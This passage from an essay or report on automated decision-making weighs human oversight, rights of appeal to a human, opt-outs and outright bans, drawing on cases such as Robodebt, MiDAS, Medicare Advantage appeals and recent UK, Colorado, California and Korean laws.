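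Green would move the scrutiny to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, and the public or an elected body would have to approve. Some uses would be off limits. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy program could handle parking fines largely alone, while a judge would mostly or entirely decide prison sentences. Any agency that relied on human oversight would first have to show in experiments that its staff could provide it, and then keep monitoring them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* similarly argues for testing, after an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations even over several rounds.

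This seems the best protection against an agency that buys a bad program and puts an officer's name on its decisions. It might well have exposed the Dutch score before it harmed anyone. But it protects people as a group. An elected council could approve a system that is unkind to an unpopular minority, and when a properly approved program refuses a claimant, still nobody has judged her claim.

In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl examines the purposes people have given for the right in Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has achieved none of them. He would replace a general right to a human "in the loop", meaning inside the process that produces each decision, with ways of securing human agency before, after and above that process. For example, people might help set a system's aims before it runs, contest its results afterwards,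 and supervise the institution that uses it.

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) support his verdict on the law. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, they had already called Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right". But they wrote before the SCHUFA ruling, which made it considerably harder for a company to avoid the article by leaving the last step to someone else. A badly enforced right may also need better enforcement more than replacement.

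Whether the replacement works also depends on its purpose. Having people design the system and oversee it as a whole could do more for accuracy and equal treatment than having thousands of hurried reviewers check individual decisions. That may be the better use of the money for most benefit claims, but it can't make anyone answerable for an individual prison sentence.

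## A right of appeal to a human

A right of appeal to a human is attractive in practice because it gives staff more time for each case they review. Staff who have to check all 10,000 refusals might have 72 seconds for each. If only 500 claimants ask for a check, the same staff can spend 24 minutes on each of their claims, but nobody checks the other 9,500.

### What an appeal has to contain

The disability claimant first needs notice that a program refused her and that she can appeal, which agencies don't always give. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports of American states that failed to tell people about a decision, explained it inadequately or left out how to appeal. It also cites a survey in which 230 social media users said they had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had trouble, often because the platform gave them no instructions.

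She also needs reasons, to know what to dispute. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that an account of how a program reached its answer doesn't show whether the program followed the rules that apply. If the letter lists the symptoms that counted against her but not the criteria for the benefit, she can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

A claimant who is given a good explanation of a decision may still be unable to prove that it was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot check it. Stewart proposes a right to rerun the program with changed inputs, without seeing its code. The claimant could then find out whether a letter from a different doctor's practice would have changed the result.

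Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 cases where they had some evidence of how the system behaved, and in 1 of 11 where they had none. He warns that this doesn't show that the evidence caused the success, because people with strong cases are more likely to find evidence. His classification may also account for part of the gap. In borderline cases, he counted challengers as having evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such claims are probably more likely to succeed anyway.

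The claimant must then be able to reply and to add facts that the form didn't ask for. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals don't let users supply supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

The reviewer needs the power to change the result, and the scope of the review also matters. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) borrows a distinction from administrative law. In a *merits review*, the reviewer asks whether the decision was right, given the facts, the law and official policy. In a *judicial review*, a court asks only whether the agency decided lawfully. The claimant needs a merits review because an agency can follow a lawful procedure and still be wrong about how often she can cook.

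Both the claimant and the agency need deadlines, because an agency without one can defeat an appeal by delaying it. If the claimant has only ten days, someone whose illness comes and goes may be too ill to appeal in that time.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the original decision takes effect before the appeal is heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments, since they may have nothing else to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop a disability benefit first and hold the hearing afterwards. It reasoned partly that this benefit wasn't based on financial need and that medical reports would usually settle the question. That reasoning doesn't fit a claimant who has no savings and whose doctor sees her only on her better days.

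### How much the law should spell out

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people should have an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to system-wide safeguards such as audits. It sorts possible versions of this right by two choices.

The first choice is between a rule and a standard. A contestation *rule* fixes the details in advance, including what the notice must contain, how to complain and how quickly the institution must answer. A contestation *standard* gives people the right to contest a decision but leaves institutions, regulators or courts to work out the details. The second choice is whether to guarantee only a procedure or also to set substantive grounds, which are the requirements a decision must meet to be upheld.

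American law on credit card bills sets out both the grounds for disputing a charge and a detailed procedure for doing so. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge, for example because the goods never arrived. The card company must resolve the dispute within 90 days at most, and cannot collect the disputed amount until it has. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision has no detailed procedure and no grounds of its own. American copyright law has detailed steps for getting a removed video back online, but they mostly concern procedure, while the EU's "right to be forgotten" gives people grounds for removing search results and leaves much of the procedure open.

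A standard can adapt to very different decisions, but the institution that made the decision usually designs the appeal process, and it has an interest in losing few appeals. For benefits and parking fines, which affect many people in similar ways, a rule seems better, since hardly anyone will go to court over the meaning of "contest" to recover a €60 fine.

The lack of grounds matters most in the private sector. A disability claimant can point to a statute that defines who qualifies. A bank customer usually has no right to a loan, so her appeal can't establish that she should get one. A person at the bank can hear the appeal, admit that the program misread her salary, and refuse her again for some other lawful reason.

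### What people get if they don't appeal

Appeals serve explainability best, because people need reasons before they can decide whether to appeal. An agency with a proper appeal system therefore has to explain its refusals to everyone, including people who never appeal. Those who do appeal also get the reviewer's reasons.

Answerability is different, because a reviewer answers only for the refusals that people appeal. Everyone else has only the chance to make someone answer, which is worth something. A claimant who read her refusal letter, thought it was right and let the matter drop has little to complain about, but the chance to appeal did nothing for one who was too ill to open the letter.

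Solidarity requires an exchange between the claimant and the reviewer, so only people who appeal can have it, and many people who appeal won't. The agency would have to let them talk to the reviewer, which is the most expensive part of an appeal.

### How many errors an appeal leaves

Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 people's claims. If a share *a* of those people appeal, and the reviewer corrects the refusal for a share *c* of those who appeal, then 1,000 × (1 − *a* × *c*) errors remain uncorrected.

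| Wrongly refused people who appeal | Reviewers correct 50% | Reviewers correct 80% | Reviewers correct 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 920 | 905 |
| 50% | 750 | 600 | 525 |
| 90% | 550 | 280 | 145 |

If only 10% of wrongly refused people appeal, even perfect reviewers would leave 900 of the 1,000 errors uncorrected. An agency in that position gains much more from getting people to appeal than from training its reviewers. With reviewers who correct 80% of the errors they see, raising the share who appeal from 10% to 50% fixes another 320 refusals. To get below 200 errors, the share who appeal and the share of errors reviewers correct both have to be above 80%.

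Appeals may also change who bears the remaining errors. Suppose half of the wrongly refused claimants are well educated and 40% of them appeal, but only 5% of the other half do. With the same reviewers, 340 errors remain in the first group and 480 in the second. The program wrongly refused equal numbers in each group, so the gap comes from the difference in appeal rates. Huq warned of this danger when he said that wealth and education may predict who asks for a review.

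An agency can't infer its error rate from the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose 10% of an agency's refusals are wrong, and 100 wrongly refused people and 180 correctly refused people appeal. If the agency reverses 80 of the wrong refusals and none of the correct ones, it has reversed 29% of the refusals it reviewed. If only 20 of the correctly refused people had appealed, it would have reversed 67%, with the same program and the same reviewers.

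### Appeals against American health insurers

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled Americans. Doctors often need the insurer's permission before treating a patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, found that insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those.

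These figures show how people behave when a large institution turns them down and they can appeal. Insurers use AI in some of their reviews, but the data don't distinguish refusals by a machine from refusals by a nurse or doctor.

Insurers changed about 380,000 refusals after an appeal, and about 3.6 million more stood because nobody appealed. The four-fifths reversal rate among appealed refusals may not apply to the rest, since doctors presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. KFF adds that some reversals may have happened because the first request lacked a document. But if just 11% of the unappealed refusals were wrong, they would outnumber all the refusals changed on appeal.

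The rates also varied widely between insurers. People appealed 1.6% of refusals by Kaiser and 19.9% by CVS, and the share of appealed refusals that were reversed ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Someone's chance of getting a mistake corrected therefore seems to depend a good deal on who insures them, although the insurers' patients and requests also differ.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. This doesn't show that insurers became stricter, because the newer data cover only the largest insurers and leave out urgent requests. A more useful comparison is with other kinds of insurance in the same year. Insurers reversed 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal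 insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the patient has to appeal only once. This doesn't happen in the other two kinds of plan. Federal inspectors have suggested that the automatic review makes insurers take the first appeal more seriously.

### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform that removes their post, suspends their account or leaves up something they reported. They complain to the platform first, and the platform must not decide the complaint by automated means alone. They can then take the dispute to an independent body.

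By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Many of the original decisions must have been automated, since the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* classes 43% of 3.8 billion moderation decisions over six months as fully automated. But the appeal figures don't separate these from decisions involving a person, so nobody can tell from them whether platforms reverse automated decisions more often.

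In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46.2% for TikTok and 9.6% for YouTube. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok's moderation is much worse. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok removed or restricted 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these automated decisions. Both the 46.2% and the 97.6% could be right, because people who know they broke the rules seldom complain. However, both figures come from TikTok, and they may not cover the same period.

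Platforms also suspended users about 1.65 million times in those six months for making plainly unfounded complaints, and YouTube made more than 90% of these suspensions. Some limit on abuse is reasonable, but the risk of suspension may also discourage people with valid complaints.

Very few people go on to an independent body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes, or one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms had decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of those that reached a decision, often by default. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform hadn't sent the disputed content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. When it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

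The Centre's rulings aren't binding, so a platform can withhold the evidence, lose by default and leave the account suspended. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150. Its decisions took 65 days on average. An independent reviewer with time to think is of little use without the file or the power to change the result.

### When people have to disprove the decision

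Having to prove the machine wrong can be a much heavier burden than asking for an appeal. People who received a demand for repayment under Australia's Robodebt scheme could appeal in the usual way, by asking the agency for a review and then going to a tribunal. Before Robodebt, officials had often checked a suspected overpayment with the person's employer. Under the scheme, the agency instead asked the person to explain why their tax records didn't match the income they had reported, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the program treated their averaged yearly income as proof of a debt.

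Some people did appeal and win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government neither challenged these rulings nor stopped the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so others with the same problem couldn't cite them. Averaging continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it.

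Michigan's MiDAS system, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims from 2013 to 2015, made it even harder for people to defend themselves. When records didn't match, the program sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, it found that they had committed fraud. They owed the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds. Many learned of the finding only when the state took the money, after the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed.

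The state's unemployment agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the program had made alone and reversed 85% of them. It reversed 44% of another 22,589 findings in which an employee had played some part. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, though the employees may have handled different kinds of cases. Even 44% is a terrible reversal rate for accusations of fraud.

In both schemes, silence counted as evidence against the person. But people may not reply because they are ill, have moved or don't understand the letter. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the institution using the AI should have to show that its decision was fair and complied with the rules. This seems clearly right when a government demands money or alleges fraud. For a new disability claim, the agency can't carry the whole burden of proof, because only the claimant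 knows what her days are like and she has to describe them. Once she has, the agency should have to show that its program read her answers correctly.

Carney's rulings also show why a successful appeal should help more people than the one who brought it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a single challenge can uncover a systemic error. When a reviewer finds one, the agency should look for the same mistake in other files, including those of people who never complained. If a single fault caused 400 of the 1,000 wrong refusals in the example above, one successful appeal could in principle lead the agency to correct all 400.

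### The UK's 2025 act

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has relied more on appeals. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Companies and public bodies may now make significant decisions by machine alone in many more cases, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

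The disability claimant keeps more of the old protection because her claim depends on health data. For decisions based on sensitive data, the act still requires either explicit consent, or a contract or law that meets a test of substantial public interest. The act's safeguards also apply when a law authorised the automated decision, unlike the minimum safeguards in the EU's Article 22.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, issued draft guidance on these appeals in March. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that a reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, relevant training and access to the original facts, and must consider any new evidence. Spot checks don't meet the requirement, because each person who asks for a review has a right to one. The institution normally has a month to respond, or three if the request is complex. The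 regulator also wants institutions to monitor how often reviewers reverse decisions, since frequent reversals may mean that the system is faulty.

The act's main gap, judged against the elements of a good appeal, is that its list of safeguards doesn't include suspending the decision or paying the claimant provisionally until the review ends. It also doesn't require an independent reviewer, since the institution that made the decision provides the human intervention. Ministers can add safeguards by regulation, but they can also specify what counts as meaningful human involvement, and so which decisions need these safeguards.

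The act lets police and similar authorities leave out the normal safeguards in some cases, such as when telling someone about an automated decision would endanger an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, without the person affected having to ask. It is odd that the law provides automatic review only when people can't know about the decision, since people who receive a letter they can't understand may need it just as much.

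### Colorado's replaced law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI. It would have let people appeal against harmful decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, with human review where technically feasible. It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, due to start on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

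The right of appeal survived in a weaker form. Under the new law, a company whose technology "materially influences" an unfavourable decision must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can have false data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Unlike the UK's safeguards, these rights cover some decisions in which a human took part. The law gives no right to opt out beforehand (DLA Piper, 2026).

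Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* describes two limits. Companies have to offer human review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, and people who are denied it can't sue, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A company that rejects 100,000 job applicants a year could argue that reviewing thousands of complaints would cost too much. But mistakes by companies that make decisions about so many people can also affect the most people.

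The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Even after January, then, little may happen when an employer ignores an applicant's request.

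### When an appeal is enough

An appeal seems enough when the case is simple, the institution can undo the harm, and people can recognise a mistake. The parking fine meets all three conditions. The driver knows whether she paid, a receipt will settle the matter, and the council can wait for its money until someone has reviewed the fine. Requiring an officer to approve every fine before it is issued would add almost no protection for her.

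A disability claim from someone who has lost both legs may also meet these conditions, as long as the agency pays quickly once it finds the mistake. The claimant will know at once that a letter saying she can walk 200 metres is wrong.

The claimant whose illness comes and goes is in a worse position. The letter correctly says that she can cook, but she may not know that how often she can cook also matters. If the program actually relied on her doctor's practice, nothing in the letter will look wrong. She also has to argue her case while ill and without an income. The agency could pay her provisionally and give her an adviser, but neither will help if she doesn't realise there is anything to appeal. For complex claims, it would be safer to send every refusal to an officer automatically. Job and loan applicants have a similar difficulty, because they rarely know how the program treated anyone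 else.

The prison sentence fails for other reasons. The convicted man can't point to a mistake if seven years is one of several lawful terms, and no court can give back the months he serves while he waits for his appeal. Nearly everyone in his position would also have every reason to appeal, so judges would have to hear most of the cases anyway, but with the machine's figure already in front of them.

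## A right to opt out before the decision

A judge who reviews a seven-year sentence set by a machine starts with that number in mind. An opt-out avoids this because the person chooses a human decision-maker before any machine has decided.

### Three ways to offer the choice

A benefits agency could offer the disability claimant this choice in at least three ways. The program could decide her claim unless she objects. An officer could decide it unless she agrees to let the program do it. Or the form could describe both routes equally and require her to choose one, with neither box ticked in advance.

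The default makes little difference to a claimant who reads the form and knows what she wants, but it can determine whether an officer or the program decides everyone else's claim. Suppose that out of 100,000 applicants, 10,000 firmly want an officer, 10,000 firmly want the program, and the other 80,000 keep whatever the default is. Officers would decide 10,000 claims if the program were the default, and 90,000 if the officer were. Neither figure measures what the 80,000 would have chosen if they had thought about it.

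Leaving both boxes empty would make more of them think about the choice. But some people will tick neither box, often because they are ill or can't follow the form, and the agency still needs a rule for them. Having an officer decide their cases seems safer, since someone who can't manage the form will probably struggle to appeal too.

### What an opt-out adds to an appeal

A claimant who appeals has to find something wrong with a refusal, perhaps while she has no income. If she opts out, an officer makes the first decision on her claim, so she doesn't have to persuade him to reject a machine's answer. He can also take responsibility for the decision, whether he approves or refuses the claim.

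An opt-out also lets people act on their own views of how much a human decision is worth. With the error rates imagined earlier, choosing an officer over the program adds three percentage points to the risk of a wrong refusal. A claimant who would accept five extra points of risk to have a person judge her claim should choose the officer. Someone who would accept only half a point should choose the program, and so might a man who expects the local office to treat him with contempt. If the agency picks one process for everybody, it overrules some people who had good reason to want the other.

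To choose this way, people need to know the error rates, including the rates for cases like theirs. The program may do much worse than its average on illnesses that come and go.

### When people should be able to choose

An opt-out works best for decisions that mainly affect the person choosing. A disability claim largely fits, although taxpayers pay for the officer who reviews it. Organ allocation doesn't fit, because patients compete for the same organs. Job applicants also compete, and an employer who scores some by machine and interviews others can't easily compare them. A prison sentence affects the victim and the public too, which is a reason not to let the defendant choose between a human judge and a machine based on which he expects to be more lenient.

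A right to opt out should also depend on whether people have reasonable grounds to disagree about the value of a human decision. Claimants have such grounds, but drivers have few over a parking fine, and many drivers who opted out would probably just want to delay paying.

The human process must also be about as quick and as good as the automated one. An institution that automated to employ fewer people may find this hard to provide.

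### Staff and waiting times

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 applications, spread evenly over a year. An officer takes two hours to decide an application and has 1,500 hours a year for casework, enough for 750 applications. If 5% of applicants opt out, the agency needs seven officers to decide their 5,000 applications. If 30% opt out, it needs 40 officers to decide 30,000 applications, with no slack for sickness or a busy month.

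If the agency prepares for 5% of applicants to opt out and 30% do, its seven officers can decide 5,250 of those claims that year, leaving 24,750 undecided. If they take claims in order and the agency hires nobody, the last person to opt out that year waits about 4.7 years. The average wait for those who opt out that year is about 2.4 years.

| Officers | Claims they can decide in a year | Longest wait if 5% opt out | Longest wait if 30% opt out |
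|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5,250 | Almost none | 4.7 years |
| 20 | 15,000 | Almost none | 1 year |
| 40 | 30,000 | Almost none | Almost none |

Few people would wait 4.7 years for a benefit, so most would give up and choose the program. The agency could then report that only about 5% of applicants want a human. To prevent this, a legislature could limit how much longer the human route may take and require the agency to hire enough officers to stay within the limit.

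A fee could also deter people from opting out. If an officer's time costs €40 an hour and each human decision takes two hours, a fee that covers the officer's time would be €80. A mortgage applicant might pay that, but a claimant without an income probably can't.

### When opting out looks like a bad sign

Opting out can also count against people. Suppose 10,000 of a bank's 100,000 loan applicants would fail to repay. Many of them know that their records look bad, so 20% of them ask for a human, compared with 4% of the applicants who would repay. The loan officers then see 2,000 people who would default and 3,600 who wouldn't, a default rate of 36%, compared with about 8% among the rest. An officer who notices this will probably become stricter, and a reliable applicant who only wanted someone to look at her irregular income may be worse off for having asked.

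The bank could tell its officers not to hold opting out against anyone, but they would still know who had done it, since they would see only those applications. Mixing in an unmarked random sample of other applications would help. The bank could also compare the officers' decisions with the program's on this sample, and publish the results for people deciding whether to opt out. But a sample as large as the group who opted out would double the officers' work.

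### How many people opt out

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people opt out of automated decisions, or on whether they do better or worse than people who don't.

Appeal rates are a poor guide to how many people would opt out. Few patients appealed against Medicare Advantage insurers, although most appeals succeeded. More people might opt out, since ticking a box takes less effort than appealing, but people who haven't yet lost anything have less reason to act. Many may not know that they have a choice, since *The right to human decision* points out that proposals for a right to a human decision have received relatively little public attention.

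California's new privacy regulations require companies that collect personal information on at least 10 million consumers to publish yearly statistics on the requests they receive, including opt-outs, according to the National Law Review. These statistics should show how many people asked to opt out, but not how humans then decided their cases.

### California's rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted opt-out rules for automated decisions in July 2025. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

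The rules apply when a business uses automated decision-making technology to make a "significant decision" about someone. The definition, as quoted by PYMNTS, covers financial services and lending, housing, education, work and pay, and healthcare. A bank customer may therefore have a right to opt out, but the disability claimant doesn't, because the rules bind businesses and not government agencies. An earlier draft also covered criminal justice, insurance, and essential goods and services, but the CPPA removed them.

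The rules cover technology only if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. The draft had also covered technology that substantially helped a human to decide. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the CPPA says it narrowed the definition to simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those elsewhere. For human involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A signature alone isn't enough, but there is no minimum review time, so an officer with 72 seconds per file might claim to meet the standard. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the narrower definition leaves many Californians unprotected.

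A company doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human. The reviewer must understand the program's output, consider any information the person sends to support the appeal, and have the authority to change the decision.

There are separate exceptions for admissions and hiring, and for assigning work and setting pay. A company can use them if its technology works for the intended purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The CPPA dropped a draft requirement that the company have evaluated the technology to confirm this. The company doesn't have to offer an appeal to use these exceptions, so a job applicant may be unable to opt out or to have a human reconsider her rejection.

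In effect, a bank customer can insist beforehand that a human make the decision only if her bank doesn't offer appeals. Many banks will probably offer them, because an appeal process costs the bank nothing until someone contests a decision. So California's opt-out may mostly work as a right of appeal.

A customer who opts out may still be scored by the program. The rules cover only technology used without human involvement, so they seem to let the bank send her to a loan officer who sees the program's score.

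The CPPA estimates that 5,233 firms will have to follow these rules, at a total cost of about $448 million over ten years. That is roughly $8,600 a year per firm, far less than a full-time loan officer's salary. The CPPA either left out the cost of human decisions or assumed that firms would have to make very few of them.

The rules on notice are better. Before a company uses the technology on someone's data, it must explain why it uses the technology, how the technology works, and how the company will make the decision if the person opts out. The CPPA added the last requirement after public comments. It is important because people can't choose sensibly without knowing what the alternative is. The company must also state in the notice that it won't retaliate against people who use their rights, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making,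 Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity*.

However, companies can put all this in their general notice about data collection, which many people won't read. The CPPA dropped a requirement for companies to send a separate notice after an unfavourable decision, when people have most reason to pay attention. That notice would have told people they could ask how the technology had been used on them, and Consumer Reports had asked the CPPA to restore it.

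### South Korea's right to refuse

Since 15 March 2024, people in South Korea have had the right to refuse completely automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. They can demand an explanation or review of any completely automated decision about them, even one they cannot refuse, according to Ius Laboris. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* reports that in September 2024 the country's data protection regulator published criteria for what counts as a significant effect and for when an institution may restrict the right to refuse.

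The English version of the law in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* lets people object to a decision the system has already made. The right therefore looks more like an appeal than an opt-out, although someone who refuses a decision doesn't have to show that it was wrong. After a refusal, the institution must stop applying the decision, have a human redo it, or take a similar step, unless it has a good reason not to.

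The Korean right to refuse an automated decision has wide exceptions. People can't refuse if the institution processes their data with their consent, under a specific law, or because a contract requires it. Article 22 of the GDPR has similar exceptions, but it still guarantees human intervention when a company relies on consent or a contract. A Korean bank customer who consented can ask for an explanation or review but can't refuse the decision. The right also excludes automatic decisions that public authorities make under a separate statute on administration, so a disability claimant may not be able to refuse either.

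### The abandoned American Blueprint

The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* covered more decisions than California's rules but was much weaker. It said that "you should be able to opt out, where appropriate", and that people should have something like an appeal, through access to a person who could quickly deal with problems. But an agency could always reply that opting out wasn't appropriate in a particular case. Nobody could have taken the agency to court over the Blueprint, because it was only guidance, whereas a regulator can enforce California's rules.

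### When consent is not enough

If an officer decides a claim unless the claimant agrees to let a program decide it, the rule protects her only if she is free to refuse. Suppose her rent is due next week, and the agency tells her that the program will answer tomorrow and an officer in five months. She will almost certainly agree to the program because she needs the money, so her consent is little evidence of whether she thinks a machine should judge her claim.

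Medical research has a stricter standard of consent. Researchers must tell participants about a study's aims, procedures and risks, and participants can nearly always withdraw. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, argues that this standard is hard to meet when a study uses AI, partly because researchers often can't explain how the AI produces its results. She thinks that outside research, a meaningful opt-out from unregulated consumer apps is "virtually non-existent". People can stop using their smartphones, but they may lose touch with their communities.

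Kane writes mainly about data collection, but automated decisions raise the same problem. A tenant who dislikes a landlord's screening program cannot avoid it by looking for another flat if every landlord nearby uses the same program.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* gives a more general reason to be wary of such choices. It takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that transform a person's life, can't be reversed, and leave the person aware of the life they gave up. She didn't mean opting out of something. She contrasted opting with *converting*, in which something overrides a person's agency and moves them into a new outlook, and with *drifting*, in which they commit themselves through small steps without noticing.

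The paper argues that AI can make converting and drifting look like opting. One of its examples is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable. Nobody forced or deceived the student, but AI is also changing the career by automating the simpler programming tasks that junior staff used to do. The paper considers this most dangerous for disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted advisers and less room for mistakes.

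It proposes three remedies. Under "existential honesty", AI systems and the institutions using them would make clear that predictions can't capture what a life someone hasn't lived will mean to that person. "Ecological rationality" means fitting guidance to people's actual circumstances, such as how badly a mistake would hurt them. "Counterfactual reparation" means helping people return to paths they gave up because a system misdirected them.

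The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Its standard for real choice is also too demanding for most automated decisions, since few loans or benefit awards change what a person values. But "drifting" describes well a claimant who gets a machine's decision because she left a checkbox unchanged. The idea of reparation also suggests that she should be able to change her mind and ask for a human officer, even after the program has refused her.

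Shany thinks the demand to opt out could extend beyond decisions. He suggests that institutions shouldn't offer psychological treatment, teaching or care for the elderly only through AI if the people concerned object.

His account of human rights also implies that the GDPR's exceptions are too generous, because they don't fully apply the test a state must meet to restrict such a right. The contract exception in Article 22 requires automation to be necessary for the contract, but that necessity doesn't show that the contract justifies restricting a human right. The exception for decisions authorised by law requires safeguards, but its wording doesn't require the state to show that no milder measure would work.

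The consent exception is harder to judge, because respecting people usually includes respecting their choices. If a well-informed customer chooses to have her bank's program decide on her loan when a loan officer could have done it just as quickly, it would be odd to say the bank violated her rights. But consent isn't enough when the alternative is much worse. A man awaiting sentence might agree to be sentenced by a machine because he would otherwise spend a year in a cell waiting for a judge. His agreement wouldn't show that the court had respected his right to a human decision.

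## Prohibiting AI from making the decision

A prohibition would stop the convicted man from choosing to have the program sentence him, even if a judge could do it tomorrow. Its defenders therefore have to show that his free and informed choice doesn't settle the matter, which defenders of an opt-out don't have to show.

People can usually waive their rights, but there are precedents for rights they can't waive on their own. In *Singer v. United States* (1965), a defendant wanted a judge to try him without a jury, and the prosecution wouldn't agree. The US Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury but no right to insist on doing without one. A right to a human judge could work the same way.

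### When consent doesn't settle the matter

One reason to overrule the convicted man is that courts punish in the public's name, and he can't waive what the court owes to his victim and his fellow citizens. This explains why a bank customer might be free to choose a program when the convicted man isn't. But the public could decide, through its parliament, to let a program set sentences. The argument therefore shows that a community may ban AI sentencing, but gives much weaker support to the claim that every community must. The ban also protects everyone other than the person being sentenced, sometimes against that person's wishes, whereas the right Ober and Tasioulas describe belongs to the person whose case is being decided.

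No appeal can give back a year in prison, but that doesn't justify banning AI from the decision rather than letting people opt out. People may consent to things that nobody can undo, such as surgery, and a human judge's mistakes are just as permanent.

A third argument is that a detainee's consent is rarely free when the alternative is a long wait in a cell. The obvious remedy is to shorten the wait. Until then, a ban on AI decisions takes away the option the detainee prefers. Courts already accept guilty pleas from people under similar pressure.

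A better version of this argument looks at how each person's choice affects later defendants. Suppose a court has 3,000 people to sentence each year and ten judges who can each sentence 300. If 1,000 defendants choose the program, the government may decide that five judges are enough. Those five can sentence 1,500 people a year, but 2,000 still want a judge, so the queue grows by 500 a year. After three years, the backlog would take the five judges a full year to clear. Each defendant may have chosen sensibly, but later defendants have a much less free choice. Laws on maximum working hours rest on similar reasoning. But a legislature could also prevent this by fixing the number of judges, which would be milder than a ban.

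The last reason for a ban is that a machine can't be accountable for a criminal sentence. If accountability is owed only to the convicted man, it is hard to see why he can't waive it, and Susienka would let people in his position choose an AI judge. If it is also owed to the public, his consent isn't enough, but then this argument is the same as the first. The argument would also be weaker if engineers built machines that could make commitments.

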